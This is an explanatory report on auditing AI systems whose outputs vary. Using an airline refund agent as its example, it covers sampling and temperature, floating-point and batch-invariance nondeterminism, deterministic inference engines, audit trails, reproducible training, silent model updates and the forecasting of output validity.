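# Auditing AI systems whose outputs vary: predictability, control and observation

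## What an audit asks of a system that can answer differently each time

An audit of an AI system is an independent, evidence-based check of that system against stated standards. Finance, health care and public administration have long relied on audits, mostly of things that don't vary, such as accounts, procedures, and software that computes the same payslip from the same hours. Large language models, by contrast, produce text piece by piece from probabilities, so the same model can answer the same request differently. People disagree about whether auditors can still reach dependable conclusions about such systems. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two aims, making a system behave predictably and building it so that other people can see, trace and check what it did.

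Suppose an airline uses a language model with access to its booking system as a customer-service agent that decides refund requests. Under the airline's policy, passengers get a refund if the airline has moved their departure by three hours or more, and a staff member must approve any refund above $500. A passenger with a $180 ticket writes that her flight has moved by four hours and asks for a refund. The agent grants it, but the connection drops before the payment goes out. She sends the same message in a new chat, and this time the agent refuses. She complains, and a month later an auditor arrives.

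The case is invented, but Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use almost the same example in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, where an airline agent approves one refund request on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. They also score this kind of inconsistency. For each task they take the share of successful runs, p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, an even split scores 0, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. They tested 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on two benchmarks, with five runs per task, and found low outcome consistency throughout.

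### How one request leads to two answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the usual ways of picking. Greedy choice always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per token. The length of each piece is proportional to its token's probability.

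Temperature, written T, changes the probabilities of the possible tokens before the software draws one. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose, unrealistically, that the whole refund decision depends on a single token, with "approve" at 60% and "deny" at 40%. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and two independent runs disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). "Approve" rises to about 69% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to about 55% at 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy choice, which always picks the most probable token, so in theory the passenger gets her refund every time. Another way to hold the answer fixed is to reuse the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random draws, because the same seed gives the same series of draws.

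In practice, neither a temperature of zero nor a fixed seed guarantees identical output. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever a model accepted the setting, and outcomes still varied, since small numerical differences in the computation can change the result of a close choice. The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) forwards a seed and a temperature to the model's provider, but its documentation doesn't guarantee identical output, because vendors and request routing differ. Some providers have removed the temperature control. According to the model marketplace OpenRouter, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores the temperature a customer sends, and the software developer Schmalbach reports the same of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

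Agents create more opportunities for outputs to diverge. An agent is a language model that can call tools (search a database, open a page, issue a payment), and the result of each call joins the text from which the model computes its next tokens. One early pick can therefore determine what information the agent has when it makes its decision. The benchmark in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) tests this dependence. In one task, a customer wants a refund on a damaged order worth $158.25, and the facts that justify approval (60 past orders, one earlier refund) are on an account page that the agent has to choose to open. *CARE* (2026) reproduces a customer-service log from 1 August 2026 that shows the same weakness in a real deployment. The customer names one merchant, the agent looks up an order from another, and the chat ends in a transfer to a human without anyone having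 looked at the right order.

Requests that look the same to a user can reach the model with different surrounding text. A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the stated inputs and configuration are the same. Configuration means everything held fixed, including model weights, software, hardware, numerical precision and settings. Whether a system is deterministic therefore depends on what counts as input. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, found that the same request for a reminder sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a notes file, depending on the context that the software passed to the model. The airline's two chats may differ in the same way, by a time stamp or a note about the dropped connection, so the auditor cannot assume that the model received the same input.

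### What an audit consists of

*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent, and evidence-based evaluation of processes, systems, or entities", typically to assess compliance with predefined standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. The rest of this report uses the word in that sense. Such an audit has criteria, evidence and an independent assessor, and professional practice adds a stated level of assurance.

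Criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor measures. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists laws, management standards and the organization's own policies among the possible sources. For the airline, the criteria are the three-hour rule and the $500 rule. XRB's *ISAE (NZ) 3000 (Revised)* (2014), New Zealand's standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, warns that without suitable criteria any conclusion is open to individual interpretation. For example, in another refund case in *CARE*, the verdict after a second review was expected behaviour, although the chat looks like a failure: the customer is frustrated, the agent never states a refund status, and the order card on the screen belongs to the wrong merchant.

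*Audit evidence*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the ISO definition, which requires evidence to be relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. Verifiability matters a good deal here. If the auditor asks the agent why it refused the passenger last month, the agent will produce a fluent explanation, but that explanation is new text that counts for little unless a record from the time supports it.

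Audits differ in how independent the auditor is. An organization can audit itself, a customer can audit a supplier, or an outside body can audit either of them. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible, partly because companies seldom publish the results. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of published audits of integrated AI systems, found that most lacked an external, independent auditor and that more than 66% were concepts or proposals.

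The level of assurance indicates how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusion. XRB distinguishes reasonable assurance, where the auditor has reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, from limited assurance, where more of that risk remains. Even reasonable assurance is less than absolute, partly because auditors test selectively and much of their evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive", so AI audits should not be faulted merely for failing to deliver certainty. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of assurance levels to the companies that build the most capable models. Their four levels range from an examination of one system over a few weeks, in which auditors take much of what the company states on trust, to continuous verification that could detect deliberate deception. In January 2026, they judged the top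 two levels not yet feasible.

### Four questions about one refund

An auditor at the airline might want to answer any of four questions, and evidence that is sufficient for one can be useless for another.

*What happened in this case?* To answer this, the auditor needs the trace, which is the recorded sequence of inputs, outputs, tool calls and settings of one run. The passenger's message and the agent's refusal are not enough. ISACA's *The AI Audit Trail* calls such a pair a transcript, because it omits what data the system retrieved, which controls applied, and which model and configuration were active. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) works through a similar case, in which a bank investigates a chatbot's mortgage advice months later. The bank needs the model version, prompt template, sampling settings and approvals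 from the day of the advice, but in many organizations these are scattered across configuration files and email threads.

A small omission from a log can prevent an auditor from reaching a conclusion. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that records a database call but neither the query nor the data that came back. At the airline, a log like that would show that the agent consulted the flight record before refusing, but not whether the record gave the wrong delay or the agent disregarded the right one. The paper also proves that if a machine-checkable rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, an auditor cannot determine from the log whether anyone complied. Without a field for staff approval, the auditor cannot test the $500 rule on any refund above that amount, however many events the airline has stored.

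*Did the declared system produce it?* The trace may name a model and a version, but the airline supplies that entry itself. The provider may have swapped the model, or the airline may have changed the instructions that precede every chat. Brundage and colleagues call the second problem configuration drift, in which the model stays the same but prompts, filters, tools or routing change, and an earlier audit stops applying without any obvious sign. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* stores a hash of every prompt and response, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. A hash can show that the refusal in the log is the one the passenger received, but not which model computed it. Identifying the model takes evidence linking the output to a particular computation, such as the statistical model signatures that Brundage and colleagues include at their second level.

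*How often does the system go wrong?* The passenger's case hardly helps here, because one wrongful refusal could come from a system that errs half the time or once in ten thousand requests. The auditor has to run many requests, many times each, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends more runs where results vary or mistakes are more serious. The auditor also has to state what counts as success. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports two figures for agents that attempt each task three times: the share of tasks with at least one correct attempt, and the share with all three correct. If the airline's agent grants a justified refund 60% of the time, independently on each attempt, the first figure is about 94% and the second about 22%. But the two figures were the same for GPT-6 Astra on one of the benchmark's task tiers, where GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable.

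No number of clean test runs can establish what the system can never do. Lowering the temperature doesn't settle it either, because, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* points out, this makes improbable tokens less likely but leaves every token some chance above zero. The useful evidence lies outside the model. If the payment software rejects every refund above $500 that lacks a staff approval, the auditor can examine that software and conclude that no output of the model will get such a refund through. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves a theorem of this type about its own audit log, for every possible sequence of model outputs. The $500 limit doesn't help the passenger, because the agent wrongly refused her a refund of $180, which is well below it.

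### Predictable, controllable, observable, traceable, auditable

People use these words loosely and sometimes interchangeably, so they need fixing.

A system is *predictable* if a specified observer can anticipate its behaviour at a specified level of detail. The airline might be able to forecast next month's share of granted refunds to within a percentage point, yet be unable to predict what the system will tell the next passenger. (Rabanser and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.) A system is *controllable* if the available inputs and limits can steer it to a chosen state or keep it out of a forbidden one. The block on unapproved refunds is a control that doesn't depend on prediction.

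A system is *observable* if someone can infer its internal states from its outputs. For example, an observer could tell whether the agent had registered the four-hour delay when it refused. A system is *traceable* if it keeps records that let someone follow a particular outcome back to what produced it. It is *auditable* if an independent party can check it against stated criteria, using evidence that party can test. A traceable system may not be auditable. If an airline keeps complete records in a database that its own staff can edit, its agent is traceable, but an outside auditor has little reason to trust the records. An auditable system may also be hard to understand. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability from transparency, which is the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, which makes its workings intelligible to people.

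### The objection and the reply

Some people think a system that can either grant or refuse the same refund is inherently impossible to audit. *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* bases this view on a requirement it calls record-determinism, under which the preserved record must determine the outcome. If the airline's record is compatible with both a grant and a refusal, nobody can reconstruct the decision from it or verify the decision independently. The paper allows a system to use randomness if the record captures every source of it, because the outcome then follows from the record. It also treats statistical audits of whole populations as a separate activity, so a low error rate would not make an individual decision auditable.

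An audit needs evidence, and identical output is only one kind of evidence. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) discusses regulated software development, where reviewers must be able to trace every change. It calls the question of whether two runs produce identical outputs "the wrong starting point" and asks instead which differences affect later steps. For example, a payment system treats two differently worded approvals the same way, but treats a refusal differently. Under the paper's approach, the model's output may vary within set bounds, and a check with conditions fixed in advance decides whether the result takes effect. The record must show how the result arose and why the check accepted it, but nobody has to reproduce the result.

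The definitions of an audit require verifiable evidence but do not specify what verifying a decision involves, so they do not settle which position is right. The auditor at the airline could establish that the record of the refusal is genuine and complete, compare it with the three-hour rule, and find the refusal wrong. Mandl and colleagues would consider that a sound way to check the refusal. On the stricter view, the auditor has confirmed that a refusal took place but cannot show that this record had to end in a refusal.

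## Where the variation comes from, and what it costs to remove it

The airline's agent granted the refund in one chat and refused it in the next. At least four things could have caused this. If the temperature was above zero and nobody fixed the seed, the software may have drawn a different token. Rounding in the model's arithmetic may have differed, which can happen even at a temperature of zero. The provider may have changed the model, or the software around it, between the two chats. Or the agent may have looked up the flight in each chat and received different records.

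In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) call variation from sampling intentional and variation from the arithmetic unintentional. Engineers can now remove both, with much less overhead than in 2025. Changes to the model or to records come from outside the computation, so better arithmetic doesn't remove the variation they cause.

Sampling looks like the easiest source of variation to remove. A temperature of zero avoids the random draw, and a seed can repeat it, although on a busy server the random numbers a request receives can also depend on which other requests the server is handling. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes how SGLang, a popular open-source engine for running language models, fixes this by computing the randomness for each draw from the seed with a fixed formula. The same input and seed then give the same token,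 but only if the model's probabilities are also the same each time, which they often aren't.

### From rounding to a different word

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. With three significant digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 is rounded to 1,250, because the exact sum, 1,253.4, doesn't fit. The rounding error in each addition depends on the running total, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 10²⁰ to 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. In a milder example, eight numbers whose exact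 sum is zero gave 102 different totals when added in 10,000 random orders.

A language model computes its probabilities from an enormous number of such sums. They usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working side by side, and small programs called kernels divide each operation among the cores. When a server has plenty of requests, a kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. With only a few requests, that would leave cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines their subtotals. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added, so the rounding can differ.

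Servers process requests in batches because this is far more efficient than taking them one at a time, and the size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server. The passenger's message might share a batch with three other requests at night and with sixty at noon. The batch size affects the order in which the kernels add up the numbers behind her answer. This changes only the rounding, and none of the other customers' text leaks into hers.

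Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in language models' outputs to GPU kernels that lack batch invariance, the property that a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in its batch. In the lab's example, one row was multiplied on its own and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose terms ran up to a million. Many engineers had a simpler explanation, that GPU cores finish in an unpredictable order and the total builds up in whatever order they finish. The lab rejects this for language models because computing a model's output normally involves no operation in which the finishing order matters, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives bitwise identical results (equal in every bit).

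A server can therefore be deterministic while its users see variation. It returns the same outputs for the same complete set of requests, but each user supplies only one of those requests and has no control over the rest. The system is deterministic if "input" means the whole batch but not if it means one customer's message, so an auditor needs to know which the provider meant before relying on its claim of determinism. The airline's provider could truthfully call its server deterministic, and the auditor might still be unable to reproduce the refusal without a record of the rest of the batch, including messages from other companies' customers.

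Most rounding differences have no visible effect. At a temperature of zero, a small change matters only when the two leading tokens have similar probabilities. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, but "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another run of the same prompt. Once the runs pick different tokens, the model is continuing a different text in each. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and again under load, generating 512 tokens for each. The two versions often agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed to the end, but after a first mismatch most diverged again almost immediately.

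In the simplified refund example, with "approve" at 60% and "deny" at 40%, rounding would be unlikely to reverse the decision directly. Rounding is more likely to affect a model that writes out its reasoning first. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens in such models often have nearly equal probabilities, and an early change of wording can lead to a different line of argument.

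### How much changes at a temperature of zero

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's place of birth as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

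The 80 different texts need not contain 80 different answers. A fact-checker would accept both versions, since Queens is part of New York City. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) counted texts and answers separately. They put 1,319 school maths problems to Qwen3-30B-A3B at three levels of server load, using SGLang's standard settings and greedy choice. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 484 and 16. Qwen's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. An auditor measuring only the error rate could have ignored the effect, but the answers to those 33 problems depended on how busy the server was.

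Changing the hardware can have larger effects. Yuan and colleagues ran four fairly small models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, again with greedy choice. On competition maths problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its answers varied by about 9,000 tokens. For the two models not trained to reason at length, the standard deviation in accuracy was below 2 points. These runs used BF16, a 16-bit number format with few significant digits. In 32-bit arithmetic, accuracy on these problems no longer varied, and it varied little on the other benchmarks. Providers rarely serve models in the 32-bit format because it takes more memory and time.

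### What a deterministic engine has to guarantee

To make a kernel batch-invariant, engineers have to make it add up the numbers for a given request in the same order, whatever the batch size. One example is attention, the operation that relates each token to the ones before it. A fast attention kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into as many equal parts as will keep the cores busy, say four parts of 250. Thinking Machines Lab fixes the size of the parts, so 1,000 tokens always make three parts of 256 and one of 232. In under a year, vLLM and SGLang both had deterministic modes built on this approach.

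Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, point out that nobody had formally defined what such a mode should guarantee for the system as a whole, and they supply a definition. It starts from a fixed configuration W, which covers the model weights, the number formats and every feature of the hardware and software that affects the values. For each token it considers a pair (ℓ, y), where y is the token and ℓ is the exact bits of the logits, the raw scores from which the software computes probabilities. For a request r in an execution T of the system, view(r, T) is the sequence of these pairs for r alone, without the other requests or the timing. The system is deterministic if, for any two executions T₁ and T₂ under W, and any two requests r₁ and r₂ with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state,

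view(r₁, T₁) ≼ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≼ view(r₁, T₁),

where ≼ means "is identical to the beginning of, or to the whole of".

The reference to beginnings covers runs that stop early. If the passenger's connection drops after 40 tokens, those 40 must match the first 40 of a complete run. The definition is strict because it compares logits, which can differ through rounding even when no word changes. Once the configuration is fixed, the only inputs that may affect the result are the prompt and the sampler state, so the rest of the batch must make no difference.

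Qin and colleagues then tested the two engines' deterministic modes with Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B. They varied four things that should not matter: the other requests in the batch, the size of the chunks in which the engine processes a long prompt, whether a passage is processed as part of the prompt or generated token by token, and whether the engine reuses stored results from an earlier request with the same opening. The table gives the number of comparisons in which the logits failed to match bit for bit, with the total for each test in the heading. FA3 and Triton are alternative sets of attention kernels.

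| Deterministic mode | Model | Batch (of 296) | Chunk size (of 90) | Prompt or generated (of 384) | Stored results (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | Llama3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| vLLM, Triton | Llama3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SGLang, FA3 | Llama3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SGLang, Triton | Llama3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 381 | 1 |
| vLLM, FA3 | Gemma3-4B | 103 | 90 | 379 | 3 |
| vLLM, Triton | Gemma3-4B | 54 | 90 | 192 | 1 |
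| SGLang, FA3 | Gemma3-4B | 90 | 20 | 379 | 4 |
| SGLang, Triton | Gemma3-4B | 40 | 20 | 381 | 5 |

Three of the four set-ups matched every time on Llama, but all four had mismatches in every column on Gemma. This is partly because FA3 selects its method using a length limit for the whole batch, so someone else's long request can change the rounding of a short one. A mismatch in the logits needn't change any token, and Qin and colleagues don't think the mismatches are necessarily bugs.

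Xin and colleagues got better results with the same modes, finding both engines' batch-invariant on Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. But in a separate test of seeded sampling, SGLang's outputs changed in all 20 cases where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling rule. An auditor therefore can't rely on the label "deterministic mode" without testing it on the particular model, kernels and mix of traffic in use.

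Vosti is also the name of an engine that Qin and colleagues built to meet their definition. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Tests cover only the cases that someone tries, so the researchers also proved the property, in two parts. The first is a machine-checked proof about the engine. It shows that, if the kernels behave as specified, each step's logits depend only on the configuration and the request's own tokens so far. Two requests with the same prompt and sampler state therefore get the same logits and the same next token at every step. The second part uses a separate analyser to check the kernels. For example, it compares a row processed in a batch with the same row processed alone, and proves that the relevant operations are the same, in the same order and on the same inputs.

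The proof assumes that the compiler, the GPU and the link between the proof's two parts are correct, and it doesn't extend to other hardware or number formats. It also took a lot of work, with about 65,000 lines of proof for 14,000 lines of engine code. And it doesn't establish that the outputs are right. Qin and colleagues note that an engine returning all-zero logits and the same token every time would satisfy their definition. An airline agent that refused every passenger would satisfy it too, which is one reason to doubt that determinism is worth pursuing for its own sake.

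### The price in speed

Thinking Machines Lab measured speed separately from the Feynman experiment, on a smaller model. With vLLM's default settings, one GPU took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short answers. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention kernel took 42, about 60% longer than the default. The lab had made little effort to optimize its kernels.

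This slowdown affects every request in the batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required determinism, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415. Their system, LLM-42, generates tokens at normal speed and then recomputes them in groups of fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. It releases the tokens that match and regenerates the rest. Only requests flagged as deterministic go through this check, and throughput in the same test was 911 tokens per second. An airline could flag requests for refund decisions but not questions about baggage.

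Xin and colleagues built Detent, a system that makes every request deterministic and runs at close to normal speed. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs can vary because the engine switches between kernels, or between settings of one kernel, as the batch changes. Detent finds the smallest set of values through which the batch affects this choice and fixes them before the server starts. For Llama-3.1-70B, six values were enough. The time per output token was 1.04 to 1.17 times normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' existing deterministic modes, and accuracy on the maths problems was about the same as in SGLang's deterministic mode.

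These figures depend on tuning the fixed values to the expected traffic. In one case, responses took 4.17 times as long with values tuned for the wrong kind of traffic as with the right values. Outputs match only when the deployment, model and fixed values are the same. Values tuned for light load can give different text from values tuned for heavy load, so anyone who wants to replay a request needs a record of the values used at the time.

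*BlockLock* (2026) does the opposite, keeping the standard kernels and fixing the size and shape of the batches they process. Speed figures for such systems come from different models and machines, so they don't give a reliable ranking. But Xin and colleagues did run their own version of LLM-42 alongside Detent. With 2% of requests flagged as deterministic, LLM-42's median response time was 15 to 20% longer than Detent's. On long documents with no live users waiting, LLM-42 was slightly faster when no more than 20% of requests were flagged.

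An auditor using a different type of GPU may still get different outputs, because batch invariance on one type doesn't guarantee the same output on another. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain that software libraries select different kernels for different GPUs, and that the GPUs' fastest arithmetic units round in undocumented ways that vary by generation. The kernels they wrote avoid those units and add numbers in an order that depends only on the problem's dimensions. In all seven test multiplications, these kernels gave bitwise identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU. An earlier method from Yuan and colleagues did so in none of the seven. The new kernels cover only the model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, so attention and other operations could still differ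 between GPUs.

Image generators have the same problem. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), their outputs can vary with the batch even when the seed is fixed, and nobody appears to have evaluated an equivalent fix.

### Replaying a model's training

An auditor may also want to check whether a model came from the data and procedure its developer describes. Training involves the same sensitive sums as running a model, spread over many machines, so repeating a published recipe normally gives slightly different weights. An auditor can't tell from that difference alone whether someone secretly added data.

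Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a training run at the company Gensyn that removes this uncertainty. Anyone can replay any single step on ordinary hardware, including PC processors, Apple chips and consumer GPUs, and should get the published result bit for bit. They distinguish determinism, the same result on the same machine, from reproducibility, the same result on different machines. Reproducibility in their sense removes the hardware from the configuration that has to stay fixed.

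To achieve it, Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum and removed many smaller differences between chips. Some chips round once when they multiply and then add, and others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so the other chips must too. The same seed can give different random numbers on different chips, so the software computes each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence. The order of the training data also doesn't depend on the number of machines. Gensyn published the data, regular checkpoints and a hash for every step, so an auditor can repeat a step and compare hashes.

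The run had 80,957 steps and took nearly 28 days on 48 high-end GPUs. At the same speed per chip, a single GPU would need over 20 minutes for a typical step and more than three and a half years for the whole run. The scheme therefore relies on many auditors who each check a few steps and together cover the whole run.

Reproducible training was about five times slower than an optimized conventional version. Gensyn's model has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on about a tenth as many tokens as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B. It scores lower on average (25.4 against 31.9). A successful audit would show that the declared data and recipe produced the weights. This would rule out a backdoor planted through undisclosed data, but not biases in the declared data. The audit is less independent because it relies on Gensyn's own proprietary library of reproducible operations.

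### What still varies when the arithmetic is fixed

If the airline's provider runs a fully deterministic engine with a fixed seed, the same input tokens always give the same answer, but the same request may not produce the same input tokens. Cooper and colleagues found this by accident. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the instructions that precede the user's message. When their tests ran past midnight, otherwise identical requests contained different dates, and up to 37.6% of prompts gave different outputs on different GPUs. With the same date, none would have. The differences looked like hardware noise until the researchers fixed the date. If the auditor resends the passenger's message a month later, a template like this one will insert a new date.

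The model behind a name can also change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, report that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases of the underlying model in nineteen months. They point out that a seed or a temperature of zero can reduce variation within one version of a model, but doesn't guarantee that the provider still serves that version. The configuration can change too. Chauvin and colleagues recount that altered system prompts (the instructions that precede every chat) reached users of the Grok chatbot on X three times in 2025. Two of the incidents were attributed at the time to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

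Chauvin and colleagues also tried to measure how often such changes happen. They queried 189 model services from 10 providers hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at OpenAI. All but three involved models with public weights, where users might have expected more stability. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

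An agent's results can also vary with conditions outside the model. *EnvPilot* (2026) tests an agent that sets up software environments, and in three trials at a temperature of zero it solved 84, 78 and 87 of 112 tasks. The paper mentions small fluctuations in the model's output, network delays and varying responses from outside services as possible causes, but the trials don't separate them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the same difficulty in testing generally, where developers may be unable to tell whether a failure came from a defect, random sampling or a condition in the environment.

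Where agents vary also affects what an auditor should record. For *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) collected 1,140 traces from six models on repeated identical requests. The agents were fairly consistent in which tools they called and in what order, scoring 0.87 on average, but less consistent in the arguments they passed to those tools, at 0.69. At the airline, an agent could always look up the flight but sometimes enter the wrong date. A log of only the tool names would make its runs look more alike than they were.

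A tool may return a different result when it is called again with the same arguments. For example, the airline may have corrected the flight record by the time the auditor reruns the refund request, and even a deterministic engine will then compute its answer from a different delay. The auditor can repeat the original computation only by giving the model the record that the database originally returned, and only if the airline kept a copy.

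## Why identical outputs do not make behaviour predictable

Suppose the airline's provider installs a deterministic engine and fixes the seed, and the airline keeps a copy of every flight record the agent reads. The auditor can now rerun last month's refused request and get the same refusal, word for word. But the next passenger will describe her delay in her own words, and the auditor can't predict from the engine's determinism whether she will get her refund.

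Cryptographic hashes, the short codes that show whether anyone has altered a log, are an extreme case of outputs that are repeatable but unpredictable. The same text always gives the same code, but the only known way to find a text's code is to compute it. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the code for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba on every computer, and the code for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Knowing one code doesn't help in guessing the other. Cryptographers wanted hashes to be unpredictable because a forger who could foresee how an edit would change the code could look for edits to an audit log that leave the code unchanged.

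Roulette is the opposite case. A European wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red. When a player bets €10 on red, the casino wins €10 with probability 19/37 and otherwise loses €10, so it gains 27 cents per bet on average. Nobody can predict where the ball will land, and after 100 such bets the casino still has a better than one-in-three chance of being behind. After a million bets, it can expect to be about €270,000 ahead, with a 95% chance that the actual figure is within €20,000 of that. This forecast holds only while the wheel's odds stay the same, just as an airline's forecast of its monthly refund rate relies on the provider not changing the model.

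### Predictable to whom, when and in how much detail

Even a hash function is predictable in some respects, since about half of all texts produce a code whose first bit is 0. A system's predictability depends on who is forecasting, how far ahead, and what they want to know.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) builds these conditions into a definition. It covers forecasting whether an output will be valid (correct, safe, or good by some other chosen measure), not what the output will say. For the airline, this means forecasting whether the agent's decision will follow the three-hour rule, which is a different problem from making the decision and can be easier. Similarly, a company that asks a language model for an original marketing speech wants to know in advance that the speech will follow the outline and contain nothing offensive, not exactly how it will be worded.

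For one system that handles each request separately, the paper defines unpredictability, Q, as

Q = min E[S(p̂(V | i, s, u), v)], where the minimum is over all forecasting methods p̂ in F_b.

Here i is the request, s the system and u the user. V is the validity of the result, v is its actual value, and S is a penalty for forecasts that miss. F_b is the set of forecasting methods available within a budget b of data, time or computing power. Q is the average penalty of the best method in F_b. One common penalty, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0). If a biased coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best forecast is always 70%, and the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. No budget can reduce this penalty, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the coin itself.

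Suppose three refund agents each decide 5% of requests wrongly. The codeshare agent is wrong whenever another airline operated the flight, and right on everything else. The random agent has a 5% chance of error on every request. The scrambled agent is deterministic and always wrong on the same 5% of requests, but nobody can find anything those requests have in common. Someone who knows about the codeshare problem can forecast that agent's errors perfectly, for a squared-error penalty of 0. For the other two agents, the best forecast is a 5% chance of error on every request, which gives an average penalty of 0.0475. Knowing that the scrambled agent is deterministic doesn't help an auditor who can't find the pattern predict its errors.

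With unlimited computing resources, the scrambled agent would be predictable. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* says that if everything about a situation is deterministic, some computable method forecasts it perfectly, but that finding this method would be intractable in practice. The airline can find out exactly how the agent will answer a passenger's message by running the agent on it. But it needs the message first, so this doesn't help it decide in March whether to let the agent handle refunds in April.

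Checking an answer before acting on it can still be useful. The paper distinguishes forecasts made before a system runs from checks made afterwards but before anyone uses the answer, and notes that the checks are easier, especially for safety. At the airline, software could compare each decision with the flight record before any money is paid.

An agent's predictability also depends on how detailed the prediction must be. Rabanser and colleagues separately measure whether an agent's repeated runs agree in outcome, in the actions taken and their order, and in cost. An agent might grant the same refund every time but make anywhere from three to thirty database calls first, so its cost would be hard to forecast even though its decision would be easy to forecast.

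### Six cars with the same average

The main example in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is a set of six imaginary self-driving systems, labelled A to F. All six have the same average validity, 62.5%, across journeys that vary in how winding the road is and how thick the fog is, but they differ in which journeys they fail on. A simple formula based only on how winding the road is predicts A's results well, and one based only on fog does the same for B. Predicting the results of C and D requires both features. For E and F, even a formula with both features predicts badly, and there may be no pattern to find.

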